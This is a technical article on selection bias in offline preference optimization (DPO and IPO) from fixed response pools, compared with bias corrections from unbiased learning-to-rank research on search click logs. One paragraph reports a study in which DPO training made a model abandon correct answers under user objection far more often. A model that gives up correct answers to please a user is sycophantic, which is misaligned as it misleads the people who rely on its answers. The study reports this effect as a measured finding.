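# Selection bias in offline preference optimization from fixed response pools

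## Preference data, response pools and direct preference optimization

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response that judges pick. In the offline form, all the comparisons exist before training begins. They make up a fixed response pool, with responses from an earlier model, a group of models or, occasionally, people.

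Judges can compare only the responses they are shown. Selection bias occurs when the choice of those responses distorts what the trained model learns about good and bad answers. Researchers faced the same problem earlier with search engines, where click logs cover only the results that the ranking program displayed, and they developed statistical corrections for it. Whether those corrections also work for language models depends on how the response pool is built and how the training loss uses it.

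### From a prompt to a stored comparison

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. Another advises the student to blame a busy week and leave the professor to deal with it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chipmaker Nvidia turned prompts like this one into data. The prompts came from collections of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, two different models from a list of 17 wrote one response each. Three to five people read both responses, and each gave a score from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with a sentence or two of justification. If anyone declared both responses invalid, the team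 removed the prompt from the dataset. The team kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the sample if those were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. For example, four scores of −3, −2, −2 and 1 would become −2.

The stored record contains the prompt, the two responses and that number. The training methods below use only the number's sign, which determines which response is labeled "chosen" ($y_w$) and which "rejected" ($y_l$). The finished dataset has 40,476 records. It doesn't show what the other fifteen models would have written to the student, or what the judges would have thought of those responses.

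### Who wrote the responses

Pools differ greatly in which models wrote the responses. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, one of the most used pools, from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They drew four models at random for each of 63,967 instructions, which gave 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Some of those responses were its own, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 has a known bias towards its own responses.

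According to *HelpSteer* (2023), a single in-house model with 43 billion parameters generated all the responses in the first HelpSteer dataset, four for each prompt. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three generations of Nvidia's Nemotron models generated 18.9%, 40.4% and 26.9% of the responses, the open model Mixtral-8x7B generated 7.9%, and human annotators wrote the remaining 5.9%.

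After the change of response writers, average response length tripled, from about 497 to 1,493 characters. Nearly every response was now coherent, so coherence correlated less strongly with helpfulness (0.50, down from 0.63), while correctness correlated more strongly (0.94, up from 0.85). The prompts and the rating procedure also changed, so these differences cannot all be attributed to the new writers. Still, a feature that is the same in every response in a pool cannot explain why judges prefer one response to another.

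Some recent pools don't use a judge to rank each pair. To train a reasoning model, *Olmo 3* (2025) takes every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model in the same family, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such records one needs a rule that connects preferences to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

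$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 50%, and a response whose reward is one point higher is preferred with probability 73%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each reward plus a random error and prefers the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, the preference probability follows the logistic curve. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference.

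The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. A language model is in this context a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

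The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

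The formula scales each response's reference probability up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

### The DPO and IPO losses

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read that formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

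$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains of that difference, apart from the factor $\beta$, is the gap

$$h_\pi(y_w,y_l) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

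The preference probability is now $\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, with no separate reward in it. Fitting the policy $\pi_\theta$ to a pool $\mathcal{D}$ by maximum likelihood gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Direct preference optimization is ordinary classification. It requires no reward model and no sampling during training, so anyone with a downloaded response pool can run it.

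One weakness shows when judges always prefer the same response. The Bradley–Terry model can then match the data only with an infinite difference in rewards, and DPO drives the rejected response towards zero probability however large $\beta$ is. Most pools make this worse, because they hold one verdict per pair, and a single verdict looks exactly like unanimity. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one and does not assume the Bradley–Terry model:

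$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ has the role of $\beta$. The gap now has a finite target, which gets smaller as regularization gets stronger. Later papers scale the formula differently, so settings do not carry over directly from one paper to another. For example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), multiplies the gap by $\beta$ and sets the target at 1.

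A single pair shows how the two losses behave. Take these invented log-probabilities, partway through training:

| Response | Under the reference policy | Under the current policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −39 | −1 |

The gap is 2 − (−1) = 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied probability of the recorded preference is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the DPO loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. The DPO loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$ at the start of training, when the policy and the reference were identical. For IPO with $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5, and the IPO loss has fallen from 25 to 4. If the gap grew to 10, the DPO loss would fall to 0.313, but the IPO loss would rise back to 25.

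In this example, the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one, with a log-probability of −39 against −40. Both losses measure movement relative to the reference, so a falling loss does not mean the model would now give the chosen answer. The calculation uses only these two responses to the prompt.

### Logging, reference and target policies

The formulas include the target policy $\pi_\theta$, which training changes, and the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which stays frozen. A third policy, the logging policy, is implicit in $\mathcal{D}$. It is usually written $\mu$ and is whatever model, mixture of models or group of people wrote the responses in the pool.

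In the textbook procedure, the logging and reference policies are the same because the developer samples the pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and then has them labelled. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset. In their own experiments, they sampled responses from the reference model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, only when training a model to write positive film reviews. For summaries of Reddit posts, the responses came from a different SFT model with similar training. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, whose responses came from an unidentified large language model.

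All three policies differ in that last case. The logging policy is the unknown model that wrote the responses. The reference policy is Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the chosen responses. The target policy started as a copy of the reference and moved away from it during DPO. The fine-tuning was meant to bring the reference closer to the logging policy, but it can only partly do so, because it imitates only the chosen responses and the logging policy wrote both the chosen and the rejected ones.

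Such mismatches are now routine. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trains versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, though neither was among the 17 models that generated its responses. Papers sometimes blur the distinction between the logging policy and the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the logging policy its own symbol, but then describe the responses drawn from it as coming from "the reference policy".

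### Offline is not the same as off-policy

The distinction between offline and online data is often confused with the one between on-policy and off-policy data. Data is offline if the responses are collected before training and online if they are collected during it. Data is on-policy if the model currently being trained generated the responses and off-policy if they came from any other source.

Suppose a developer samples two responses to each of 10,000 prompts from an SFT model, has them labelled, freezes the pool and runs DPO on that same model. The pool is offline because it is fixed before DPO begins. At the first step it is also on-policy, because the target policy is still the model that generated it. A thousand steps later, the target policy has changed, so the same pool is off-policy. If the developer instead collected new responses from a different model throughout training, the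 data would be online and off-policy.

Online training usually means that the current model generates the response pairs it is trained on. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a final training stage of online DPO, in which a reward model scores the model's own generations. Online training can use the same loss as offline training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both and varied only the source of the responses, which was a fixed dataset for offline training and the current policy for online training.

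### What the loss averages over

With an unlimited supply of labelled pairs, the DPO loss becomes an average that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write out in full:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\, y,y'\sim\mu}\big[\,p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(y,y')\big)\big].$$

The judges determine the preference probability $p^*$, the developer chooses the reference inside $h$, and the pairs come from $\mu$, which depends on who writes the responses. Changing the writers changes the pairs that the average runs over, even if every judge keeps the same opinions.

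Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and eleven forms of objection. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did so in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the researchers found no example in the DPO pool of a model giving in to a user. About half of the pool paired chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%.

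In those pairs the label records only which model wrote the response, so the experiment cannot separate the writers' influence from that of the labels. In another large part of the pool, GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 models, and training on that part alone gave less than half the increase of the full pool. When a judge reads both responses, the writer no longer determines the label. But the loss still averages over the pairs in the pool, so for any model trained this way it is unclear how much of what it has learned reflects the judges' preferences and how much depends on who wrote the responses.

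## How ranking research corrects bias in click logs

A new ranking program, or ranker, trained on a search engine's click log learns some of the old ranker's choices along with the users' preferences. Over the past decade, researchers in a field called unbiased learning to rank have developed ways to separate the two, under explicit assumptions about how people read a page of results. Learning to rank means training a program to sort documents by their relevance to a query.

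### Why a missing click is ambiguous

A click is a noisy sign that a document is relevant. A missing click is harder to interpret, because the user may have looked at the document and rejected it, or may never have looked that far down the page. *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a missing-data problem. Every document has some relevance to the user, but the log reveals only part of this information, and the chance that it reveals a document's relevance must be modeled separately.

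An older remedy was to compare a clicked document with those above it that the user had skipped. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that such comparisons can only favor the document lower on the page. For example, if a user skips the first two results and clicks the third, the third is preferred to both. Rankers trained on these pairs tended to reverse the original order.

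Most later work starts from the examination hypothesis: a user clicks on a document only after examining it and finding it relevant. In the position-based click model, the chance of examination depends only on the document's rank $k$. For a given query, the probability of a click on document $d$ is then

$$P(C=1 \mid d,k) = p_k\,R_d,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that a user examines rank $k$ and $R_d$ is the probability that a user who examines $d$ finds it relevant.

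Other click models describe reading differently. In the cascade model, which Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022) use in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* alongside the position-based one, the user reads from the top and stops at the first relevant document. The document at rank $k$ gets a click with probability

$$P(C=1 \mid d_k) = R_{d_k}\prod_{j<k}\big(1-R_{d_j}\big).$$

If the first three documents have relevances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the user reaches the fourth with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. More relevant documents at the top would lower this probability, whereas in the position-based model it would stay the same.

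Users also click on high-ranked results because they trust the search engine to put good documents there. To include this trust bias, Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, uses the formula

$$P(C=1 \mid d,k) = \alpha_k R_d + \beta_k.$$

The term $\beta_k$ accounts for clicks that a document at rank $k$ would get regardless of its relevance, and $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly clicks at that rank depend on relevance. When $\beta_k = 0$, the formula reduces to the position-based model.

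### Dividing clicks by propensities

If a quarter of users examine rank 4, each click there stands for about four clicks that the document would have received under full attention. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) applies this idea to every click. The propensity is the examination probability $p_k$. Suppose a document $d$ appears $N$ times, at rank $k_i$ on the $i$-th occasion, and $c_i$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The IPS estimate of its relevance is

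$$\hat R_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{p_{k_i}}.$$

The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes one line. Under the position-based model the expected value of $c_i$ is $p_{k_i}R_d$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c_i}{p_{k_i}}\right] = \frac{p_{k_i}R_d}{p_{k_i}} = R_d.$$

Every term in the sum has expected value $R_d$, so the average does too. The cancellation requires $p_{k_i}$ to be correct and greater than zero.

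Consider two documents, each shown 1,000 times. Document A is always at rank 1, where every user examines it, and has a relevance of 0.4. Document B is always at rank 4, where 25% of users examine it, and has a relevance of 0.6. On average, A gets 400 clicks and B gets 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 150, so a ranker trained on raw clicks would keep A on top. Dividing each document's clicks by its propensity, the probability that a user examines it, gives 400 for A and 600 for B, which correctly ranks B first.

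To train a ranker, one applies the same weights to a loss. Let $\lambda(\cdot)$ be the cost of putting a relevant document at a given rank in the new ordering. The estimated loss for one logged page is

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{d\,:\,c_d=1}\frac{\lambda(\text{new rank of } d)}{p_{k_d}},$$

and its expected value is $\sum_d R_d\,\lambda(\text{new rank of } d)$, the loss one would compute with the true relevances. Joachims and colleagues proved this for the average rank of relevant documents. Agarwal and colleagues extended the proof to any measure that adds up a function of rank over the relevant documents. Their class includes discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard score that gives less credit to relevant documents lower on the page. Only clicked documents enter the sum, so nobody has to decide why the others got no click.

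Joachims and colleagues show that accidental clicks make the estimated loss wrong, but that its expected value still puts competing rankers in the right order. This result assumes that users click on an irrelevant document they have examined with some fixed probability, lower than the probability for a relevant one. In their simulations on manually graded search data from Yahoo, the weighted ranker still outperformed an unweighted one even when 59.8% of all clicks fell on irrelevant documents.

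### The price in variance

Dividing by a small number makes an estimate erratic. A single weighted click $c/p$ equals $1/p$ with probability $pR$ and zero otherwise, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{c}{p}\right) = \frac{R}{p} - R^2.$$

For a document with a relevance of 0.6 and 1,000 views, the formula gives these figures:

| Propensity | Expected clicks | Weight per click | Standard error of the estimate |
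|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 4 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 20 | 0.108 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 100 | 0.244 |

With a propensity of 0.01, one extra click moves the estimate by 0.1. All four estimates are unbiased, but the last is close to useless without far more data.

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces every propensity below a threshold with the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would cut the standard error in the last row to 0.024, but it would also lower the expected estimate from 0.6 to 0.06. In the Yahoo simulations, the unweighted ranker beat the weighted one when there were few clicks, and clipping improved the weighted one. With more clicks, the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained on the manual grades, while the unweighted one hardly improved. Setting small propensities too high did the ranker little harm, but setting them too low could do serious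 harm. Oosterhuis finds it surprising that most papers stress that their estimators are unbiased and then clip the propensities in their experiments, which makes the estimates biased again.

The variance also depends on the unit being weighted. Cief and colleagues note that it becomes severe when the unit is a whole list of results, since every ordering counts as a separate action. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose and order ten documents from 100, so a log will hardly ever contain the particular list that a new ranker would produce. The position-based model avoids this by giving each document its own weight. Doubly robust estimators can also reduce variance by combining the weights with a fitted model of the outcome.

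### Documents that the ranker never shows

Position bias makes a click on a lower-ranked document less likely. When the page has room for only $k$ results, a document below the cut-off cannot get a click. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) call this item selection bias in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*. Such a document has a propensity of zero, so there are no clicks for inverse propensity weighting to scale up.

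Their solution works when the old ranker sometimes varied its pages. Standard IPS divides a click by the chance of examination on the page where the click happened. The policy-aware estimator divides it by the average chance over all the pages that the logging policy might have shown:

$$p_d^{\mu} = \sum_{L}\mu(L)\,p_{k(d,L)}.$$

Here $\mu(L)$ is the probability that the logging policy shows list $L$, $k(d,L)$ is the rank of $d$ in that list, and the examination probability is zero if the list omits $d$.

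Suppose document C has a relevance of 0.6, the same as B in the earlier example. The engine puts C at rank 4 in 200 of 1,000 searches and leaves it off the page in the other 800, so C gets 200 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 30 clicks. Standard IPS divides 30 by 0.25 and gets 120, or a relevance of 0.12, because it ignores the 800 pages without C. The policy-aware propensity includes the 0.2 probability that C is shown, which makes it 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing 30 by 0.05 gives 600, or the correct relevance of 0.6.

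The estimator is unbiased if every relevant document has some chance of appearing at a rank that users examine. Oosterhuis and de Rijke tested it with 100 million simulated clicks on each of two collections of real search queries. In the randomized runs, the logging policy kept the first $k-1$ results fixed and filled the last place with a document drawn at random from the rest. On data from Microsoft's Bing, with about 125 documents per query, standard IPS reached the best achievable DCG for the top five results only if the page showed more than 50 documents. The policy-aware estimator came close to the best result at every page length. Both estimators learned from the same randomized pages, so apart from the trivial case of a one-result page, randomization helped only when the weights took it into account.

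These weights can be very large. With five places and 125 candidates, a document outside the first four has a one-in-121 chance of being shown in fifth place, where one user in five looks. Its propensity is 1/605, so each click counts 605 times. A simulation can supply 100 million clicks to average out the resulting noise, but many real search engines cannot. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition*, that the method needs logging policies whose rankings differ enough, which they regard as an expensive intervention.

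Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, took an approach that does not require random pages. They adapted a two-stage method by the economist James Heckman, which economists use for problems such as estimating wages from data that include only people with jobs. In the standard form of the method, the first stage predicts from a document's features $z$ whether the engine will show it, with probability $\Phi(z^\top\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second stage fits the outcome $y$ on the shown documents only, with an added correction term:

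$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \text{shown}] = x^\top b + c\,\frac{\phi(z^\top\gamma)}{\Phi(z^\top\gamma)}.$$

The fraction, where $\phi$ is the normal density, is large for documents the engine was unlikely to show. The coefficient $c$ reflects how strongly the unobserved factors that affect whether a document is shown correlate with those that affect whether it is clicked. Because the correction term accounts for this correlation, the coefficients $b$ can be used to score documents that nobody saw.

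Zhao and colleagues explain why leaving out such a term biases the model. Suppose a search engine shows a document either because its text matches the query well or because other evidence suggests it is relevant. The weakly matching documents it shows are then more relevant than most weakly matching documents, so a model trained only on shown documents will underestimate how much a good match matters. Statisticians call this collider bias. It differs from position bias, where a document's features influence its rank and the rank influences the click.

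In tests by Ovaisi and colleagues, the two-stage method was more robust to noisy clicks than IPS. Combining the two methods was more accurate than existing corrections when position bias was moderate or absent. Zhao and colleagues argue that correcting selection bias and position bias in separate components can leave some bias behind, so they fit both in a single likelihood.

The policy-aware estimator needs at least occasional clicks on every relevant document, whereas Heckman's two-stage method extrapolates from shown documents to hidden ones. This extrapolation depends on assumptions about unobserved factors (in the standard version, that they follow a joint normal distribution). Those assumptions cannot be confirmed from a log that has no clicks on hidden documents.

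### Where the propensities come from

So far the examination probabilities have been given. In practice someone has to estimate them, and Joachims and colleagues propose a small experiment for it. For some users, the engine swaps the document at a landmark rank, say rank 1, with the one at rank $r$. The document that started at rank 1 has the same relevance in both places, so its relevance cancels from the ratio of its click rates:

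$$\frac{\text{click rate at rank } r}{\text{click rate at rank } 1} = \frac{p_r R_d}{p_1 R_d} = \frac{p_r}{p_1}.$$

Only the ratios between propensities are needed, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant does not change which ranker comes out best. To estimate these ratios, the team swapped the top result with the result at a random rank among the first 21, for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. The estimated propensities fell to about 0.12 at the lowest ranks.

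Swapping results makes some pages worse, so companies are reluctant to do it. Intervention harvesting uses accidental swaps in existing logs, such as when two rankers in an A/B test placed the same document at different ranks for the same query. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet et al., 2024) used three versions of the method. One compares neighboring ranks, another compares each rank with a fixed rank, and the third compares all pairs of ranks. The method works best when the ranks differ for reasons unrelated to relevance. If an engine moved a document up because it suited a particular user better, the extra clicks would look like an effect of position.

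A third group of methods estimates propensities and relevance together from the log. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this requires an accurate model of relevance, which is at least as hard to get as the ranker itself.

In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) took their relevance estimates from outside the log. At Viator, a travel site, live experiments are scarce and teams plan them months ahead. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the relevance of the results for 8,439 logged searches on a scale from 0 to 100. To estimate positional bias, they grouped results with the same score, divided the click rate at each position by the click rate at the first position, then averaged these ratios over scores.

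Viator shows its results in a grid, and the estimated examination probability did not decline steadily from one position to the next. In the second row, for example, it rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth, at the edge of the screen. A ranker trained with these estimates as propensities matched the production ranker on a standard offline score and beat it by roughly 2% on a version that gives more weight to bookings from lower positions.

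The approach assumes that, among results with the same score, position gives no further information about relevance. The researchers support this by reporting nearly identical curves for results with high, middling and fair scores. But if the production ranker used information that the language model lacked, that information could have distorted all three curves similarly.

### Two-tower models and strong logging policies

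Many companies use two-tower models, which learn the effects of position and relevance at the same time. One neural network, or tower, scores the document and another scores its position. Training adds the scores together to predict clicks:

$$P(C=1 \mid d,k) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_d).$$

After training, the company discards the position score $\theta_k$ and ranks documents by $\gamma_d$. In 2023 Yunan Zhang and colleagues reported that such models got worse as the ranker used to collect the clicks got better. They attributed the decline to confounding. A good ranker puts relevant documents at the top, so position and relevance are correlated, and the model cannot separate their effects on clicks.

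*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) separates two problems within this explanation. The first is that the log may not contain enough information to determine which document is better. In the example of A and B, A is always at rank 1 and has a click rate of 40%, while B is always at rank 4 and has a click rate of 15%. On the model's scale, these rates correspond to sums of −0.41 and −1.73. With $\theta_1$ fixed at 0, $\gamma_A = -0.41$. If $\theta_4$ is also 0, then $\gamma_B = -1.73$ and B is worse than A. If $\theta_4$ is −2, then $\gamma_B = 0.27$ and B is better. Both solutions fit the log perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not help.

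Swapping documents between ranks removes the ambiguity. Not every document has to be swapped. Two ranks are linked when the same document has appeared at both, and it is enough for these links to connect every rank to every other, directly or through other ranks. Hager and colleagues prove that similar documents at different ranks can also link those ranks, provided that the relevance tower gives similar documents similar scores.

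The second problem remains even when the log can settle the question. At the best fit, the score of each document satisfies

$$\sum_k \mu(d,k)\,\big[P(C=1 \mid d,k) - \sigma(\theta_k+\gamma_d)\big] = 0,$$

where $\mu(d,k)$ is the probability that the logging policy puts $d$ at rank $k$. If the model can reproduce user behavior exactly, every bracket is zero and the weights $\mu$ make no difference. If it cannot, the fit has to balance errors against each other, and the logging policy determines how much each error counts. The loss for direct preference optimization is also an average weighted by a logging policy, over pairs of responses instead of documents and ranks.

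The simulations bear this out. They used the features of the Bing dataset and a million training sessions for each setting. With a correctly specified model and enough variation in the log, even the strongest logging policy left the estimates of position bias untouched. The researchers then broke the model in three ways:

- They fitted a linear relevance tower to users whose preferences were nonlinear.
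- They gave the tower only 100 of the 136 features that the logging policy used.
- They let the logging policy sort documents by expert grades, which the features cannot fully predict.

The estimates were inaccurate in all three cases, and the error grew as the logging policy became less random. A policy that deliberately put the worst documents first caused errors just as large, so the errors come from uneven placement rather than from good ranking itself. Zhang and colleagues also used the third setup in their experiments. When Hager and colleagues replaced it with a ranker trained on the features, most of the reported decline disappeared.

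To correct this, they weighted each observation by $1/\mu(d,k)$, as if every document had appeared equally often at every rank. The estimates then agreed across all logging policies with some randomness, but they were still slightly wrong, because the weights remove the influence of the logging policy but do not fix the flaw in the model. The weights had no effect for a fully deterministic policy.

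### Click behavior that no weighting can correct

All the estimators above assume a particular click model. Oosterhuis turned the question around and asked which kinds of click behavior such estimators could ever correct. The argument covers any method that converts each click or non-click into a number $f(c,x)$, where $x$ describes how the page displayed the document, and then averages the numbers. For a document with a fixed display, the expected result is

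$$P(C=1)\,\big[f(1,x)-f(0,x)\big] + f(0,x).$$

This is a straight-line function of the click probability. It can equal the relevance $R_d$ for every document only if the click probability is also a straight-line function of relevance, $\alpha_x R_d + \beta_x$. Click probabilities have this form under position bias, trust bias and the cascade model. In the cascade model, $\alpha_x$ is the probability that the user clicked on no higher-ranked document, which depends only on the other documents.

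Comparative choice does not have it. Suppose a user looks at the whole page and picks one document with probability

$$P(C=1 \mid d) = \frac{R_d}{\sum_{d'}R_{d'}},$$

a rule that economists know as the Plackett–Luce model. If the relevances of the other documents add up to 0.01, raising $R_d$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the click probability only from 91% to 95%. To undo that curve one would need a weight that depends on $R_d$, the unknown quantity. Oosterhuis concludes that no estimator of this kind can be unbiased here, whatever the amount of data.

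The Bradley–Terry model of preference labels applies the same rule to a choice between two items, with $R = e^{r}$. Averaging a response's weighted wins therefore cannot recover its reward $r$. Direct preference optimization instead fits a model of the choice to the data, which is closer to how two-tower models treat clicks. Oosterhuis proves a weaker guarantee for fitted click models, which is that with unlimited data they find the true relevances only if no other values minimize the loss equally well. The example of A and B at fixed ranks showed that this condition depends on the data as well as the model.

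### Results on real search logs

Most of this evidence comes from clicks simulated with a click model that the researchers chose. Joachims and colleagues also ran a live test on the search engine for scientific articles. They trained a weighted ranker on about 7,200 clicks from 21 days and compared it with the engine's hand-tuned ranker by interleaving. This method mixes the results of two rankers on one page and counts the clicks each ranker's results receive. The weighted ranker did significantly better.

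A much larger test became possible in 2022, when the Chinese search engine Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion search sessions, with expert relevance grades for 397,572 query-document pairs. In the first experiments on it, by Lixin Zou and colleagues, none of four corrections did significantly better overall than a ranker trained on raw clicks. Hager and colleagues found problems with those experiments. Sorting the test documents at random scored higher than any of the trained rankers, the IPS method had used propensities from a software library instead of from Baidu's data, and placeholders made up about a fifth of the documents.

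They removed the placeholders, estimated the propensities from the log and trained their own language model to represent queries and documents. They then trained small rankers on 1.8 million sessions and tested them on 6,985 queries with expert grades. The table gives the DCG for the top ten results, averaged over five runs. Pointwise losses treat each document separately, listwise losses compare all documents on a page, and LambdaRank compares pairs and gives more weight to those that most affect the final score.

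| Training loss | Raw clicks | With a correction for position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.55 | 7.64 (two-tower), 7.66 (regression EM), 7.44 (IPS) |
| Listwise | 7.84 | 7.89 (IPS), 7.89 (dual learning) |
| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |

No correction gained more than 0.11, while switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank without correction gained 0.69. When the researchers trained whole language models with these losses, the corrections had larger effects, but no more favorable ones. The two-tower correction raised the pointwise score from 7.25 to 7.46, and IPS lowered it to 6.30. The best model used the listwise loss on raw clicks and scored 8.48, compared with 7.45 for the same loss with IPS.

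The clicks did show position bias. Intervention harvesting and regression EM, which infers examination and relevance together from similar documents, rely on different information, but both found a similarly steep decline in attention down the page. The corrected pointwise rankers also predicted clicks better than the uncorrected one. They had learned the effect of position, but their rankings still did not agree much better with the experts.

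One possible reason is that users and experts value different things, in which case a better correction for clicks need not raise a score based on expert grades. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, scored 9.54 and beat every ranker trained on clicks, even when the rankers had the BM25 score as an input.

Another possible reason is the choice of documents. The rankers learned from the ten or so results that Baidu had displayed, while the experts graded documents from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training log. The study's corrections all address position bias and cannot supply clicks for documents that Baidu never displayed. Hager and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right, and they caution that one search engine does not represent all others.

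## Where selection enters a response pool

In a click log, the old ranker determines which documents can receive clicks. In a response pool, the logging policy and the people who assemble the pool determine which responses can receive a judge's preference. Most terms from click research have a counterpart in preference data:

| Click log | Response pool |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
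| Ranker that was running when users clicked | Logging policy that wrote the responses |
| Showing a document on the page | Sampling a response and putting it in a pair |
| Click | Preference for one response in a pair |
| Chance that a user examines the document | Chance that the response enters a comparison |
| New ranker | Target policy |

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the right-hand column in causal terms. The prompt is the context, the pair of responses is the treatment, and the preference is the outcome. An earlier model produced the responses in the pool, some were more likely than others to reach the annotators, and only part of the material got labels, so the treatments were not assigned by chance as they would be in a randomized experiment. The paper sets out a research agenda for applying causal methods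 to this problem.

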